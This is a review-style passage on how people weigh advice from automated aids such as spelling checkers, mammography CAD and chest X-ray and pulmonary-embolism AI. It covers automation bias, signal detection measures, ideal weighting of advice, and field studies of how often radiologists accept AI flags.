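A separate dictation test of 30 words avoids this problem. When Gadala and colleagues used its scores instead, the effect of ability on easy passages was no longer significant (p = 0.098), but the three-way interaction still was (p = 0.037 or 0.038, depending on how they counted errors). Together, the tests make it plausible that different people need different settings, but they are a poor basis for deciding who should get which setting.

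In the dictation test, knowing how to spell helped people correct errors but did not make them better at leaving correct words alone. Across the four passages, good spellers left an average of 23 misspellings uncorrected, compared with 36 for poor spellers, but they spoiled about as many correct words (an average of 7.3, compared with 7.6). Galletta's earlier letter experiment had a similar result.

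Participants in Gadala's spelling experiment always had a checker, so the experiment compares two settings but can't show whether either was worse than no checker. The British trial compared readers with and without CAD, but only at one setting.

"Easy" and "difficult" are not comparable across the two studies either. In the trial, readers working alone recalled about 90% of the women with easier cancers. In the spelling experiment, people left roughly half of the 60 misspellings uncorrected, although the checker had flagged most of them. The easy passages may therefore have had more in common with moderately difficult cancers than with easy ones. This would help explain why a missed target seemed to matter most for able people on difficult cancers in one task and on easy passages in the other.

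### Why checkers miss errors and CAD marks healthy tissue

Outside the laboratory, the aids that writers and mammogram readers use differ greatly in how readily they raise a flag. Word 2007 introduced a contextual spelling checker, which looks for real words in the wrong place, such as "to" in "it is to expensive". Graeme Hirst of the University of Toronto tested it on 1,400 examples and found that it missed most errors but was almost always right when it flagged one. In Microsoft's *An academic evaluation of the Office 2007 contextual spelling checker*, program manager Thierry Fontenelle defends this choice, writing that users tend to prefer unobtrusive tools and switch off those they consider unreliable.

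According to Microsoft, 96% of the checker's flags were right, and it caught about 40% of errors. Hirst reported that it caught only 20–25%. Fontenelle objects that Hirst had created the errors artificially and left out common confusions such as "then" and "than", which the checker specifically targeted. Hirst's preferred alternative caught 50% of errors, but only half of its flags were right.

In a text with 100 such errors, Microsoft's figures imply that its checker would raise 40 correct flags and fewer than two false ones. The alternative would raise 50 correct flags and 50 false ones. Catching ten more errors would mean about 48 more false flags, and many writers would probably not find that worthwhile.

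Hirst warned that, with the cautious setting, users who learn to believe the checker's flags may also start to trust it when it flags nothing, thinking, "If Word says it's right then it's right". They would be wrong to trust a checker that misses more than half of these errors. Hirst suggested that a checker with more visible mistakes might serve users better.

The makers of early CAD took the opposite approach and accepted many false flags to avoid misses. In the British trial's mammogram sets, CAD left only 23–41% of the healthy women without a prompt. AuntMinnie's *Studies show CAD matches up well with CR mammo, FFDM* describes another early system that detected 89% of cancers, with 2.2 false marks per four-image case.

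Newer software does not always make fewer marks than older software. *Evaluation of an Artificial Intelligence System for Detection of Invasive Lobular Carcinoma* tested an AI aid on 124 patients with this type of breast cancer and found an average of 3.9 false marks per mammogram.

AuntMinnie's *CAD falls short of double reading for breast cancer detection* describes a screening study of about 6,100 women in which readers had to dismiss 180 false prompts for every true one. When CAD correctly marked a cancer that a reader had missed, the reader ignored or overruled the prompt 78% of the time. The readers may have become so used to dismissing false prompts that they also dismissed true ones.

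CAD's makers could not have matched the spelling checker's reliability simply by raising the threshold. If six women in 1,000 have cancer and an aid detects 40% of those cancers, 96% of its flags will be right only if it wrongly flags no more than about one healthy woman in 10,000. Such an aid would be far better at recognizing cancer than early CAD was. The two aids were therefore tuned differently partly because cancers are rare, and partly because missing a cancer does more harm than missing a misspelling.

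### More false cues, more overlooked abnormalities

An aid that marks too much can also make people miss things. In *Soft-copy mammographic readings with different computer-assisted detection cuing environments* (Zheng, 2001), seven radiologists read 120 cases once without cues and four times with them. Of these cases, 85 contained a mass or a cluster of calcifications. The aid marked either 90% or 50% of the abnormalities and added either 0.5 or 2.0 false cues per image.

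The seven radiologists performed best with the most accurate cues, and better than with no cues. As the cues became less accurate, their performance fell and they missed significantly more abnormalities in areas without a cue. All seven showed the same trends. Gadala and colleagues note that some performed worse with inaccurate cues than with none. Zheng, Swensson and colleagues studied the question further in *Detection and classification performance levels of mammographic masses* (2004), and Alberdi and colleagues interpret both studies as showing that poor combinations of missed targets and false cues can harm performance.

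Poller, Zheng and colleagues (2002), in *Detecting abnormalities in noncued areas of digitized mammograms*, looked at one reader who ignored the cued areas and searched only the rest. Without cues, this reader found 76% of abnormalities; with cues, the reader found only 43–60% of those in uncued areas. Raising the number of false cues from 0.5 to 2.0 per image made the result worse. One reader is weak evidence, but the study suggests that an aid's marks may still influence readers who decide to ignore them.

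*Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* proposes that the cues may draw attention away from the rest of the image. False cues also take time to check. For either reason, lowering the threshold to reduce the aid's misses may cause the reader to miss more abnormalities.

Alberdi and colleagues trace the general point to Sorkin and Woods, who used signal detection theory in 1985 to show that the setting at which an aid performs best on its own is not always best for the person using it.

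Zheng's findings do not all apply directly to early CAD. At 2.0 false cues per image, a standard four-image case would have eight, about four times as many as early products produced. The lower rate of 0.5 per image is closer to what readers saw in practice, and at that rate accurate cues helped.

The experiment varied the quality of the aid as well as its threshold. An aid with 50% sensitivity and 2.0 false cues is worse in both respects than one with 90% sensitivity and 0.5 false cues, and changing the threshold alone would not make both worse. Gadala and colleagues came closer to testing the threshold alone, because their two settings produced the same number of mistakes.

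### How much tuning can explain

Differences in how readily the aids raise a flag might explain why some writers act on false flags while mammogram readers often dismiss them. A writer who has used Word for years has learned that most of its flags are worth acting on, whereas a reader used to early CAD has learned that almost all of its prompts are false. Both may bring these reasonable habits to experiments in which the aid makes unusually many mistakes. If so, people might treat the two aids much more alike after long use of versions that were right equally often.

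No one has tested this by giving writers and radiologists aids with matching rates of correct and false flags. The spelling experiment and Zheng's study show only that, within each task, changing the aid's pattern of mistakes changes how well people perform. The idea also fits poorly with the detailed reports from the British trial. The CAD tool used there marked features on the images of most healthy women, yet readers still became more suspicious of the harmless features it marked.

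The aids also differ in which targets they miss. A dictionary-based checker reliably finds "disbeleive", which many writers overlook, but misses slips such as "form" for "from", which a careful writer can easily spot. CAD in the British trial mostly missed the same cancers as the readers, so it was least reliable where they most needed help. Gadala's simulated checker was more like CAD than a real checker in this respect, because its specific setting missed a third of the hardest misspellings.

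Alberdi and colleagues propose tuning CAD's threshold separately for different kinds of cancer, so that CAD is most sensitive to the kinds readers tend to miss. Raising or lowering the threshold for all kinds together would not make CAD's failures differ from readers' failures. With separate thresholds, CAD could also place fewer marks overall, because readers seldom need help with the other kinds.

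## Whether people accept more advice from a better aid

People get the full benefit of a better aid only if they rely on it more than they relied on the old one. A higher acceptance rate does not prove that they do. Suppose someone accepts 90% of an aid's correct advice and 40% of its wrong advice. If the aid is right 60% of the time, they accept 70% of its advice. If it is right 90% of the time, they accept 85%, even though their attitude to the aid hasn't changed. A measure such as c avoids this problem.

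### Recognizing a better aid without feedback

In a University of Bath doctoral thesis, *Automated Assistance and Perceptions of Trust and Confidence* (2022), Zijlstra used such a measure in five experiments on writing. An imperfect aid advised participants as they chose the better of two similar sentences or judged whether a single sentence was correct. The aid also showed an estimate of how likely its suggestion was to be right. The task is closer to checking grammar than to finding misspellings, because similar sentences can both look acceptable.

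Participants were more willing to accept advice from a more reliable aid, and could recognize how well an aid was doing even without feedback on its performance. They also did better with a more reliable aid, trusted it more and felt more confident in their answers. But they still underused a highly reliable aid.

Participants' trust in similar systems and belief in their own ability affected performance less than Zijlstra had expected from earlier research, though belief in their own ability may matter more when the aid's advice is weak. Participants were more confident in their correct answers than in their incorrect ones, so they had some sense of when they needed help. But they overestimated their chances of being right during the task, which may be one reason they underused the best aid. Someone who is right 75% of the time but thinks they are right 90% of the time will overrule good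 advice too often.

Without feedback, people can judge an aid by how often it agrees with their own answers. Suppose a task has two possible answers, and the person and the aid make errors independently. A person who is right 80% of the time will agree with an aid that is right 60% of the time on 56% of items, and with one that is right 90% of the time on 74%. That difference is easy to notice. For a person who is right only 55% of the time, agreement rises only from 51% to 54%, which is too small a difference to notice. People can therefore recognize a good aid more easily in tasks they already do well, where they need it less. A writer can judge a spelling checker by the many words they are sure of, but a mammogram reader learns little about CAD from its marks on shadows they can't interpret.

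In a word-association experiment, however, people preferred hints attributed to an algorithm over those attributed to a person, whatever the quality of the advice. *Did my computer say it best?*, from the University of Georgia, reports that Aaron Schecter and colleagues asked 154 people online to find a word that links three others, such as "ball" for "base", "room" and "bowling". After answering, participants saw a hint that supposedly came from either an algorithm or a person, and could change their answer. They were 92.3% more likely to use a hint attributed to an algorithm. Those who took the algorithm's hints were twice as confident in their answers as those who took a person's, but 13% less likely to be correct.

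This result concerns the label on the advice more than the advice itself. People could prefer algorithms at every level of quality and still accept good hints more often than bad ones from both sources. The result does show that a label can make people more confident without making them more accurate. Participants also had little chance to learn that a particular algorithm was poor if they saw only a series of separate hints, whereas Zijlstra's participants saw an estimate of reliability with the advice.

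### How much weight advice deserves

To say that people underuse an aid, researchers need a standard for how much they should use it. Probability theory provides one. Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a 20% chance means odds of 1 to 4. A likelihood ratio shows how much more common a piece of evidence is when the thing is true than when it is false. If the person's impression and the aid's advice are independent once the truth is fixed, then:

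posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of one's own impression × likelihood ratio of the advice

Suppose 10% of the patients who have a certain chest X-ray have a lung disease, so the prior odds are 1 to 9. A radiologist sees a shadow that is six times as common in patients with the disease, which raises the odds to 6 to 9, a probability of 40%. An AI then gives a probability of 31%. That is odds of 4 to 9, four times the prior odds, so across all patients this score is four times as common in those with the disease. Multiplying the radiologist's odds by four gives 24 to 9, or 73%.

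That answer is wrong if the AI is reacting to the same shadow. Most healthy patients have clear lungs and score near zero, which is why a score of 31% looks suspicious. But among patients who have a shadow like this one, the same score might be reassuring. Suppose 40% of the healthy patients in this group get that score, but only 20% of those with the disease do, because most of them score higher. The correct likelihood ratio is then one half, and the odds fall to 3 to 9, a probability of 25%. If the radiologist ignored the overlap, they would raise the probability when they should lower it.

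An ordinary spelling checker's errors are probably more independent of its user's than CAD's are, since in the British trial CAD mostly missed the same cancers as the readers. A writer can therefore get closer to the right answer than a radiologist can by simply adding the aid's evidence to their own. The radiologist also has to judge how much of the AI's evidence is new.

### People adjust too little

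In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley (2017) measured how far people fall short of the standard when the two sources are independent. In three experiments, students and other adults judged whether blue or orange dots were more common in an image. In each image, 52% of the dots were likely to be one colour and 48% the other. The researchers told participants that an automated aid was right 93% of the time and gave them feedback after every answer, which are nearly ideal conditions for learning how much to rely on an aid.

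Participants were right about 84% of the time on their own and about 90% with the aid. They would have done better by always following the aid. Combining their judgments with the aid's evidence in the best possible way would have raised accuracy to roughly 96%.

To see what strategy participants might be using, Bartlett and McCarley compared participants' d′, a measure of how well they told the colours apart, with the predictions of seven models. The table combines the results from all three experiments.

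| How the person uses the aid | Predicted d′ minus observed d′ |
|---|---|
| Averages both estimates of the evidence, giving the more accurate source more weight | +1.00 |
| Averages both estimates with equal weight | +0.92 |
| Shifts the cut-off by the ideal amount after each verdict | +0.69 |
| Answers "orange" if either the person or the aid favours orange | +0.46 |
| Leaves every decision to whichever source is more accurate | +0.29 |
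| Follows the aid in 93% of disagreements | +0.11 |
| Settles each disagreement by tossing a coin | −0.27 |

In the first model, which is the ideal strategy, sensitivities combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

d′ (combined) = √[d′ (person)² + d′ (aid)²]

The aid had a d′ of 3.0. Participants averaged about 2.2 on their own, so ideal use of the aid would have brought them to about 3.7. They reached about 2.7 with it.

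Participants' results most closely matched the model in which people side with the aid in 93% of disagreements, equal to its accuracy rate, a strategy psychologists call probability matching. However, the model predicted much larger shifts toward the aid's verdict than participants made, so they probably weren't using that strategy. Bartlett and McCarley think it more likely that participants moved their cut-off in the right direction after each verdict, but not far enough.

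The ideal shift follows from the odds formula. For an aid that is right a share r of the time, in a task where both answers are equally common, the cut-off should move toward the aid's verdict by:

ln[r / (1 − r)] / d′ (person)

For these participants, that comes to about 1.19. They moved by 0.54 when the aid chose orange and 0.60 when it chose blue, about half as far as they should have. In terms of odds, they treated an aid that was right 93% of the time as if it were right a little under 80% of the time.

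In a rival model that fitted the data equally well, each person who disagrees with the aid follows it at some fixed rate, however confident they are in their own judgment. But the best fit required these rates to be spread evenly across people, from never to always. Bartlett and McCarley find it implausible that people have no common tendency, though their data can't rule it out.

Participants also ignored useful information about the quality of each piece of advice. In two of the experiments, each verdict came with a number showing how strong the evidence was, but participants did no better than those in the other experiment, who saw only the verdict. Giving points for correct answers made no clear difference either.

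The formula for the ideal shift implies that people should rely more on the aid when it is more reliable, and also when the task is harder, because their own d′ is lower. *Leaving money on the table* (2025) varied the aid's reliability and the task's difficulty in a study of 127 people. Participants made less than ideal use of the aid throughout, and fell furthest short when it was most reliable and when the task was hardest. The paper concludes that people don't increase their reliance enough as the aid improves or the task gets harder.

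This pattern agrees with Zijlstra's results. People accept more advice from a better aid, but the increase is too small, so the gap between what they gain from the aid and what they could gain widens as the aid improves. A better spelling checker or image aid may therefore help less in practice than its accuracy suggests.

### An AI that reads the same X-ray

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that professional radiologists also give an aid too little weight. The study's 227 radiologists assessed chest X-rays from a set of 324 patients, reporting how likely each abnormality was and whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. Before starting, the radiologists learned how the AI had performed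 in earlier research and saw its output for 50 example patients. Only 16% later said they thought the AI was inaccurate, so general distrust is unlikely to explain the results.

Many chest abnormalities have no definitive test, so the researchers averaged the probabilities given by five chest specialists and counted an abnormality as present if the average exceeded 50%. Accuracy in this experiment means agreement with those specialists.

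The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions shrank the average gap between their probabilities and the AI's by 18%, but did not improve their average accuracy. The clinical history helped, reducing their average distance from the specialists' verdict by 4%.

The average again combined gains and losses. The AI's predictions made radiologists more accurate when they gave an abnormality a very low probability, and less accurate when the probability was in the middle of the range. They also made radiologists more accurate when their own first opinion was uncertain, and less accurate when they had been confident that nothing was wrong.

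The pattern for confident radiologists may be partly an artefact. A radiologist who correctly reports a probability near zero has almost no room to improve at a second reading, so any large change makes the estimate less accurate. Sorting the cases by the AI's probability avoids this problem, so the evidence that uncertain predictions cause harm is stronger.

Agarwal and colleagues then estimated how the radiologists combined the two sources. They used a version of the odds formula in which each source has a weight:

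ln(posterior odds) = w₁ × ln(likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction) + w₂ × ln(odds from one's own reading)

The odds from a radiologist's own reading already include the prior. A radiologist who combined the evidence correctly would give both weights a value of 1 and use a likelihood ratio that allowed for the overlap between the sources. In the best-fitting version, w₁ was 0.26 and w₂ was 0.88, and radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent of what they had seen themselves. Two other versions, which assumed that radiologists allowed for some or all of the overlap, fitted much worse. Even in those, the AI's prediction had at most about half the weight of the radiologist's own reading.

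In the earlier example, a radiologist with these weights would go from 40% to about 50% after seeing the AI's score of 31%. That is a much smaller rise than the formula for independent evidence gives, but the correct answer was 25%. The radiologist has given the AI too little weight and has still moved their estimate in the wrong direction in response to its score.

If the AI had instead given a probability of 1%, the same radiologist would have lowered their estimate to about 27%. Treating the evidence as independent would give 6%. The AI probably helps in this case, though less than it could. A radiologist's judgment can therefore improve with a confident prediction and get worse with a middling one.

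The estimate of overlap assumes that the probabilities a radiologist reported without AI, for all the abnormalities, capture what the radiologist noticed in the image, which the researchers could not observe. If those probabilities leave out something that both the radiologist and the AI detected, the estimated likelihood ratios will be somewhat wrong. But the drop in accuracy after uncertain predictions does not depend on the model, and giving useful evidence too little weight could not have caused it without some further error.

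Agarwal and colleagues also considered whether fear of liability might make radiologists willing to raise their probability of an abnormality but never to lower it. The data are evidence against this, because radiologists lowered their probabilities when the AI gave a very low probability of an abnormality.

These results show only that radiologists do not distinguish well between the AI's more and less informative predictions. Since everyone saw the same AI, we can't tell from them how radiologists would respond to a better or worse one.

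### When advice contradicts a confident opinion

A single weight may be too simple to describe how people take advice. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) collected 60,252 pairs of opinions from 377 US residents. ("DGP" stands for data-generating process, here the way the advice is produced.) In each of 160 rounds, participants saw a photograph of a face and estimated the probability that the person was over 21. An AI assistant then gave one of two verdicts, "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their estimate.

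On average, the participants moved only seven percentage points toward the aid's verdict. They moved most when the verdict contradicted a confident opinion, and less when they had been unsure. They hardly moved when it confirmed a confident opinion.

The weighted odds formula instead predicts that advice moves confident opinions less. Advice with a likelihood ratio of 4 should move someone from 50% to 80%, but only from 5% to 17%. Kovach and colleagues fitted the formula to their data, in the form that Agarwal and colleagues had used for radiologists, alongside two rules that allow larger moves from confident opinions. Both rules predicted the participants' average responses better than the formula did.

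One possible reason is that some confident answers were careless, and being contradicted made people look again. Another is that people take a verdict to mean their answer should fall within a certain range. After an "over 21" verdict, for example, participants who had already given a probability above about 62% tended to keep it, while those below that raised theirs.

Only half of the participants received details about the AI's training, its overall accuracy and how often it gave each verdict for people over and under 21. Both groups showed the same three patterns, so knowing more about the aid did not make people combine its advice with their own opinion in line with the formula.

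Spelling checkers and image-reading aids can give advice in different forms, which may affect how people respond. A red underline marks a word as wrong without giving a probability, and the advice in the photograph experiment also came without one. The radiologists reading chest X-rays saw probabilities, and many current mammography products attach a score to each mark. A rule based on responses to one kind of advice may therefore not apply to the other.

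### Confidence gained from agreement

Advice can change people's confidence without changing their decisions. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026) asked ten radiology residents in Romania, who had three to 12 months of experience in breast imaging, to rate 223 breasts from 112 mammography examinations. Four weeks later, the residents saw the same images again, together with their first ratings and the level of suspicion assigned by an AI, and could change their BI-RADS category or their confidence in it.

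Readers changed the category in 9.7% of the 2,230 readings and their confidence rating in 19.2%. Confidence rose in 372 readings and fell in 57. The share of readings with high confidence (4 or 5 on a five-point scale) rose from 70% to 81%, while exact agreement with two expert radiologists rose only from 46.6% to 47.6%.

The residents tended to change their ratings in line with the level of suspicion the AI reported. When it found nothing, they lowered the category 67 times and raised it 12 times. When it reported high suspicion, they raised the category 63 times and lowered it three times. Of all 216 changes, 61% brought the rating closer to the experts' and 37% took it further away. The residents identified 82% of the breasts that the experts considered suspicious enough for a possible biopsy, up from 72% at first, with almost no increase in false alarms.

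In 325 readings, residents changed only their confidence, and in 83% of these they chose "trust in AI over initial judgment" as the reason. That figure probably exaggerates how much they deferred to the AI, because the only other options were that the AI had highlighted an overlooked finding and "other/unclear". Residents who felt more confident because the AI agreed with them had no option that described this, and trust in the AI was the closest.

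Some of the extra confidence may also have come from seeing the images a second time. The residents had no second session without the AI, so Cîrlig and colleagues could not separate the AI's effect from the effect of rereading.

It is reasonable to become more confident when another source agrees, if that source has independent evidence. But the AI had analysed the same two-dimensional mammograms as the residents, and not the tomosynthesis (X-ray slices through the breast) that they also had. Its agreement was therefore weaker confirmation than agreement from a second test would have been. If the residents overlooked this overlap, as the chest radiologists seem to have done, they would have become too confident even without changing their ratings.

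Residents seldom changed the category when they were already confident. They changed it in 27% of readings with an initial confidence of 2, but in only 3.6% of those with a confidence of 5. This does not necessarily conflict with the photograph experiment, in which people changed their answers most when they were confident. The residents' figures include all the readings in which the AI agreed with them, and people in the photograph experiment also hardly changed their answers when the advice agreed with them.

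Knowing when to be confident may help people decide when to accept advice. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, tested this with the data from the 227 chest radiologists. Martin compared each radiologist's average accuracy without AI with their average confidence in those readings. A smaller gap meant that the radiologist's confidence better matched their ability.

Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those with a smaller gap gained more from the AI. A gap smaller by one standard deviation went with an extra gain of 0.49 percentage points, nearly as large as the average gain of 0.52 points that Martin calculates for the whole group across 15 kinds of finding. Among radiologists with the same gap, the less accurate gained more, presumably because they had more errors to correct.

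The result is only suggestive. It is not statistically significant in the largest of the experiment's three parts taken alone, or when Martin uses a different measure of how well confidence matches accuracy. The analysis also can't show that training radiologists to judge their own ability better would help them use an AI.

### How people can neglect advice and still follow it into error

Even an ideal user follows a good deal of wrong advice, because they can't know which pieces are wrong. This partly explains why people follow wrong advice in many experiments, despite findings that they give aids too little weight.

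The table below uses the figures from the coloured dots. It assumes 10,000 decisions by people with a d′ of 2.2 and perfectly steady cut-offs, helped by an aid that is right 93% of the time.

| Weight given to the aid | Wrong advice followed (of 700) | Correct advice rejected (of 9,300) | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 1,262 | 1,357 |
| Half the ideal weight | 213 | 425 | 638 |
| Ideal weight | 371 | 106 | 477 |
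| Complete obedience | 700 | 0 | 700 |

People who ignore the aid still agree with 95 of its wrong verdicts, because they make the same mistakes on their own. People who give the aid half the ideal weight, as in the experiments, agree with 213. The difference, 118, is the number of errors the aid has caused, which is the strict definition of automation bias. An ideal user would agree with 371, more than half of the aid's wrong verdicts, and so would show more automation bias but make fewer errors overall.

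An experimenter would conclude that people trust the aid too much after looking only at the 700 wrong verdicts, and too little after looking only at the 9,300 correct ones. Many of the image-reading experiments contained far more wrong advice than a good aid would give, which makes experimenters more likely to conclude that people trust the aid too much. Giving the aid less weight would reduce errors on such a set of cases but increase them wherever the aid is usually right.

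The table assumes that the aid and the person make errors independently. When the same feature misleads both, even a small weight on the aid's advice can turn a correct decision into a wrong one, as with the radiologist who went from 40% to 50% when the right answer was 25%. A low average weight therefore doesn't protect against such errors in particular cases, especially when both the image and the aid's output are ambiguous.

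Agarwal and colleagues found that 48% of the radiologists in their study became more accurate with the AI, and that the radiologists differed in how much weight they gave its predictions. A group that gives advice too little weight on average can include some people who give it too much.

People may weigh an aid's advice reasonably, given the evidence they have, and still misjudge the aid's quality. One simple statistical rule estimates reliability from a few cases by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the observed results. After the ten correct ratings that opened Dratsch's experiment, this rule would estimate the supposed AI's accuracy at 11 in 12, or 92%, but only 70% of the later ratings were correct.

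## Acceptance in everyday use over months and years

A person who uses the same aid at work for years sees far more of its advice than a participant in an experiment, who can get the wrong idea of the aid's quality from ten correct suggestions. Unlike in the laboratory, nobody at work has picked out cases on which the aid fails, and a wrong decision can harm a patient. Records from work can therefore show whether the patterns from experiments last. Their main weakness is that they seldom show which advice was right.

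### Five years of lung scans

In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) studied an AI that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. Doctors who suspect a clot order a CT scan with a dye that makes blood vessels appear white, and a radiologist searches hundreds of cross-sectional images for dark gaps in the vessels. A large academic health system introduced the AI at eight sites between August 2019 and July 2022. The data cover 117,063 scans and 389 radiologists from 2012 to 2024, but many scans predate the AI. The results on agreement come from the 53,880 scans with an AI prediction, and 187 radiologists worked in the AI period.

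When the AI detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue and displays an orange alert. The alert previews the most important image, with a heatmap over the suspicious area. Otherwise, the scan keeps its place and gets a grey indicator. In practice, the alerts nearly always arrived after the radiologist had opened the scan, so they served as a check during reading.

On average, the radiologists diagnosed a clot in 84.1% of the scans that the AI flagged, and found none in 97.2% of those it did not flag. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues conclude that radiologists accept the AI's negative findings more readily than its positive ones. The table below counts scans instead of averaging across radiologists, which raises the 97.2% to 98%.

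| Per 1,000 scans | Radiologist diagnosed a clot | Radiologist found no clot | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI flagged a clot | 89 | 17 | 84% |
| AI flagged nothing | 16 | 878 | 98% |

### Agreement is not accuracy

Radiologists agreed with 84% of the AI's positive findings and 98% of its negative ones, but this gap need not be a bias. Per 1,000 scans, they disagreed with about as many positive findings (17) as negative ones (16). The percentages differ because the AI flagged only about 106 of every 1,000 scans, so 17 disagreements are a much larger share of its positive findings than 16 are of its 894 negative ones. Someone who ignored the AI and diagnosed clots at random in 10.5% of scans would agree with 89.5% of its negative findings and only 10.5% of its positive ones.

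Even a perfect radiologist would show a gap, because the AI's positive findings are wrong more often than its negative ones. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite a pooled sensitivity of 88% and specificity of 86% for AI systems of this type. If 10% of patients have a clot, such a system correctly flags 88 scans per 1,000 and wrongly flags 126, so 41% of its positive findings are right. It misses 12 clots and correctly clears 774 patients, so 98.5% of its negative findings are right. The hospitals' AI must have wrongly flagged fewer scans than that, because it flagged only about 107 per 1,000.

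The AI's exact accuracy is unknown because the researchers compared its findings with the radiologists' reports, not with an independent assessment. If the AI and the radiologist both missed a clot, the scan counted as agreement, so the study can't measure the omission errors that appeared in the laboratory.

Agreement also overstates the AI's influence on the radiologists. They diagnosed clots in 10.11% of scans before they had the AI and 10.25% afterwards, so they would presumably have reached many of the same conclusions without it.

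Some managers compare how often radiologists agree with an aid to the aid's known accuracy. In Smithsonian magazine's *How A.I. Will Reshape Radiology*, Nina Kottler, chief medical AI officer of Mosaic Clinical Technologies, gives the example of radiologists who accept 99 out of 100 results from a tool that is 95% accurate. At least four of the accepted results would be wrong. Accepting exactly 95 would not prove good judgment either, because some of those 95 could still be wrong.

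### Learning or growing deference

In the first year, radiologists rejected about 30% of the AI's positive findings. By the second year they rejected about 12%, and the rate then stayed roughly stable. Throughout, they diagnosed a clot in 2–3% of the scans the AI had not flagged.

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues offer two main explanations for the fall. Radiologists may have learned from patients' outcomes that the flags deserved more trust, or they may have gradually stopped evaluating the flags critically. Alberdi and colleagues also warn that users of any such aid can become too reliant on it over time.

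Whether the change was good for patients depends on how often the flags were right. Suppose 88 of every 100 flags were right. In the first year, radiologists rejected 30, at least 18 of which must have been real clots, so accepting more flags was an improvement. If only 70 were right, radiologists could have made no mistakes in the first year, but in the second year, when they rejected only 12, they accepted at least 18 false flags. The rejection rates fit both cases, but an independent panel could distinguish between them by examining the flagged scans that radiologists rejected early on and those they accepted later.

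The other evidence is mixed. If radiologists had become more deferential to the AI in general, they should also have diagnosed fewer clots that it had not flagged. The average rate of such diagnoses hardly changed, though it started too low to fall much, and the median radiologist's rate did decline.

Radiologists seldom get the clear feedback they need to learn from outcomes, because the CT scan is itself the standard test for clots. They may still have learned by examining the marked spots and finding more of them convincing than they expected. Participants in Zijlstra's writing experiments could also recognize a good aid without feedback.

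Factors other than a change in individual radiologists' habits may explain the fall. The group of radiologists reading these scans changed over time, and five of the eight sites joined later than the rest. The yearly averages also weight small and large sites equally. The vendor improved the interface during the study, and hospitals may have encouraged radiologists to agree with the AI to avoid missed diagnoses and lawsuits. Radiologists also read about twice as many of these scans per month as they had before the AI, which may have left them less time to dispute a flag.

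If radiologists accepted more of the same kinds of AI flag and changed nothing else, they should have diagnosed about 19 more clots per 1,000 scans. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues saw no discernible change in the diagnosis rate, but the rate varied between 7% and 14% from month to month, which could hide a rise of that size. If there was no rise, the flags may have changed. For example, the AI may have raised fewer doubtful ones.

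Repeat scans are a weak check on who was right. Of 35,896 patients, 3.8% had another scan within 30 days. When only the radiologist had diagnosed a clot on the first scan, the radiologist and the AI both found none in 54% of the repeat scans, and in 31% the radiologist again diagnosed a clot that the AI did not flag. When the radiologist had rejected the AI's flag, both found no clot in 65% of the repeat scans and both found one in 31%. The radiologist did not reject a flag again in any of these repeat scans.

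These groups were small, with about 48 and 26 patients, judging by the percentages. A clear second scan does not prove that the first diagnosis was wrong, because a clot can dissolve with treatment. Even when both had diagnosed a clot the first time, they agreed on one again in only 36% of the repeat scans. A new clot can also form within a month.

### Differences between radiologists

Some radiologists rejected far more flags than others. At the 95th percentile (the level that only one radiologist in 20 exceeded), the rejection rate was around 65% at first, 30% by year two and about 50% by year five. The median rate fell from around 20% to zero. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the rebound may reflect the most sceptical radiologists returning to their own judgment after deferring too much.

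Small samples probably exaggerate these differences. A radiologist with the median workload of 5.4 scans a month would see about seven flags a year. Even if every radiologist had the same 16% chance of rejecting each flag, about 9% of those who saw seven flags would reject three or more, and about 30% would reject none.

Agreement with positive findings did not differ significantly with experience. It ranged from 80.6% among radiologists at least 21 years out of medical school to 87.2% among those six to ten years out. This is compatible with Dratsch's experiment, in which experienced radiologists were less swayed by wrong ratings, because an expert who accepts more correct flags and rejects more false ones can have the same agreement rate as a novice.

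Women agreed with 88.4% of positive findings and men with 82.0%. That difference was statistically significant (p = 0.037), but it was one of several comparisons and could easily be due to chance.

The software also recorded how often radiologists hovered the pointer over an alert. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues used this to measure engagement and divided the radiologists into four groups.

| Share of positive alerts hovered over | Agreement with positive findings |
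|---|---|
| 8% | 81% |
| 18% | 88% |
| 26% | 91% |
| 45% | 81% |

The least engaged radiologists may have relied on their own judgment instead of the AI, while the most engaged may have examined its evidence and found reasons to reject it. The doubt could also have come first, since a radiologist who doubts an AI flag has more reason to look at the evidence behind it.

Radiologists rejected 15.4% of flags on night shifts and 18.5% on day shifts. Tired radiologists may defer more, which would explain the lower rate at night, but a difference of this size could also be due to chance.

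### Early CAD in ordinary practice

Mammography has a longer record of everyday use. In 2007, Joshua Fenton's group reported on 43 US centres, seven of which began using computer-aided detection (CAD) between 1998 and 2002. At those seven, specificity then fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and the biopsy rate rose by about 20%. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but only 156 women with cancer had mammograms with CAD, and the rise was not statistically significant. The cancer detection rate hardly changed, going from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000 mammograms.

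These rates put d′, the ability to tell women with cancer from healthy women, at about 2.1 both before and after CAD. The cut-off for recall, c, fell from about 0.22 to 0.07. The radiologists became more willing to recall women but no better at recognizing cancer. Overall accuracy was lower with CAD in a comparison that included the other 36 centres, although those centres had somewhat different patients and radiologists.

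In the experiments by Taib's and Alberdi's groups, by contrast, readers with an aid recalled fewer women. Those experiments would have poorly predicted how early CAD affected recalls in clinical practice.

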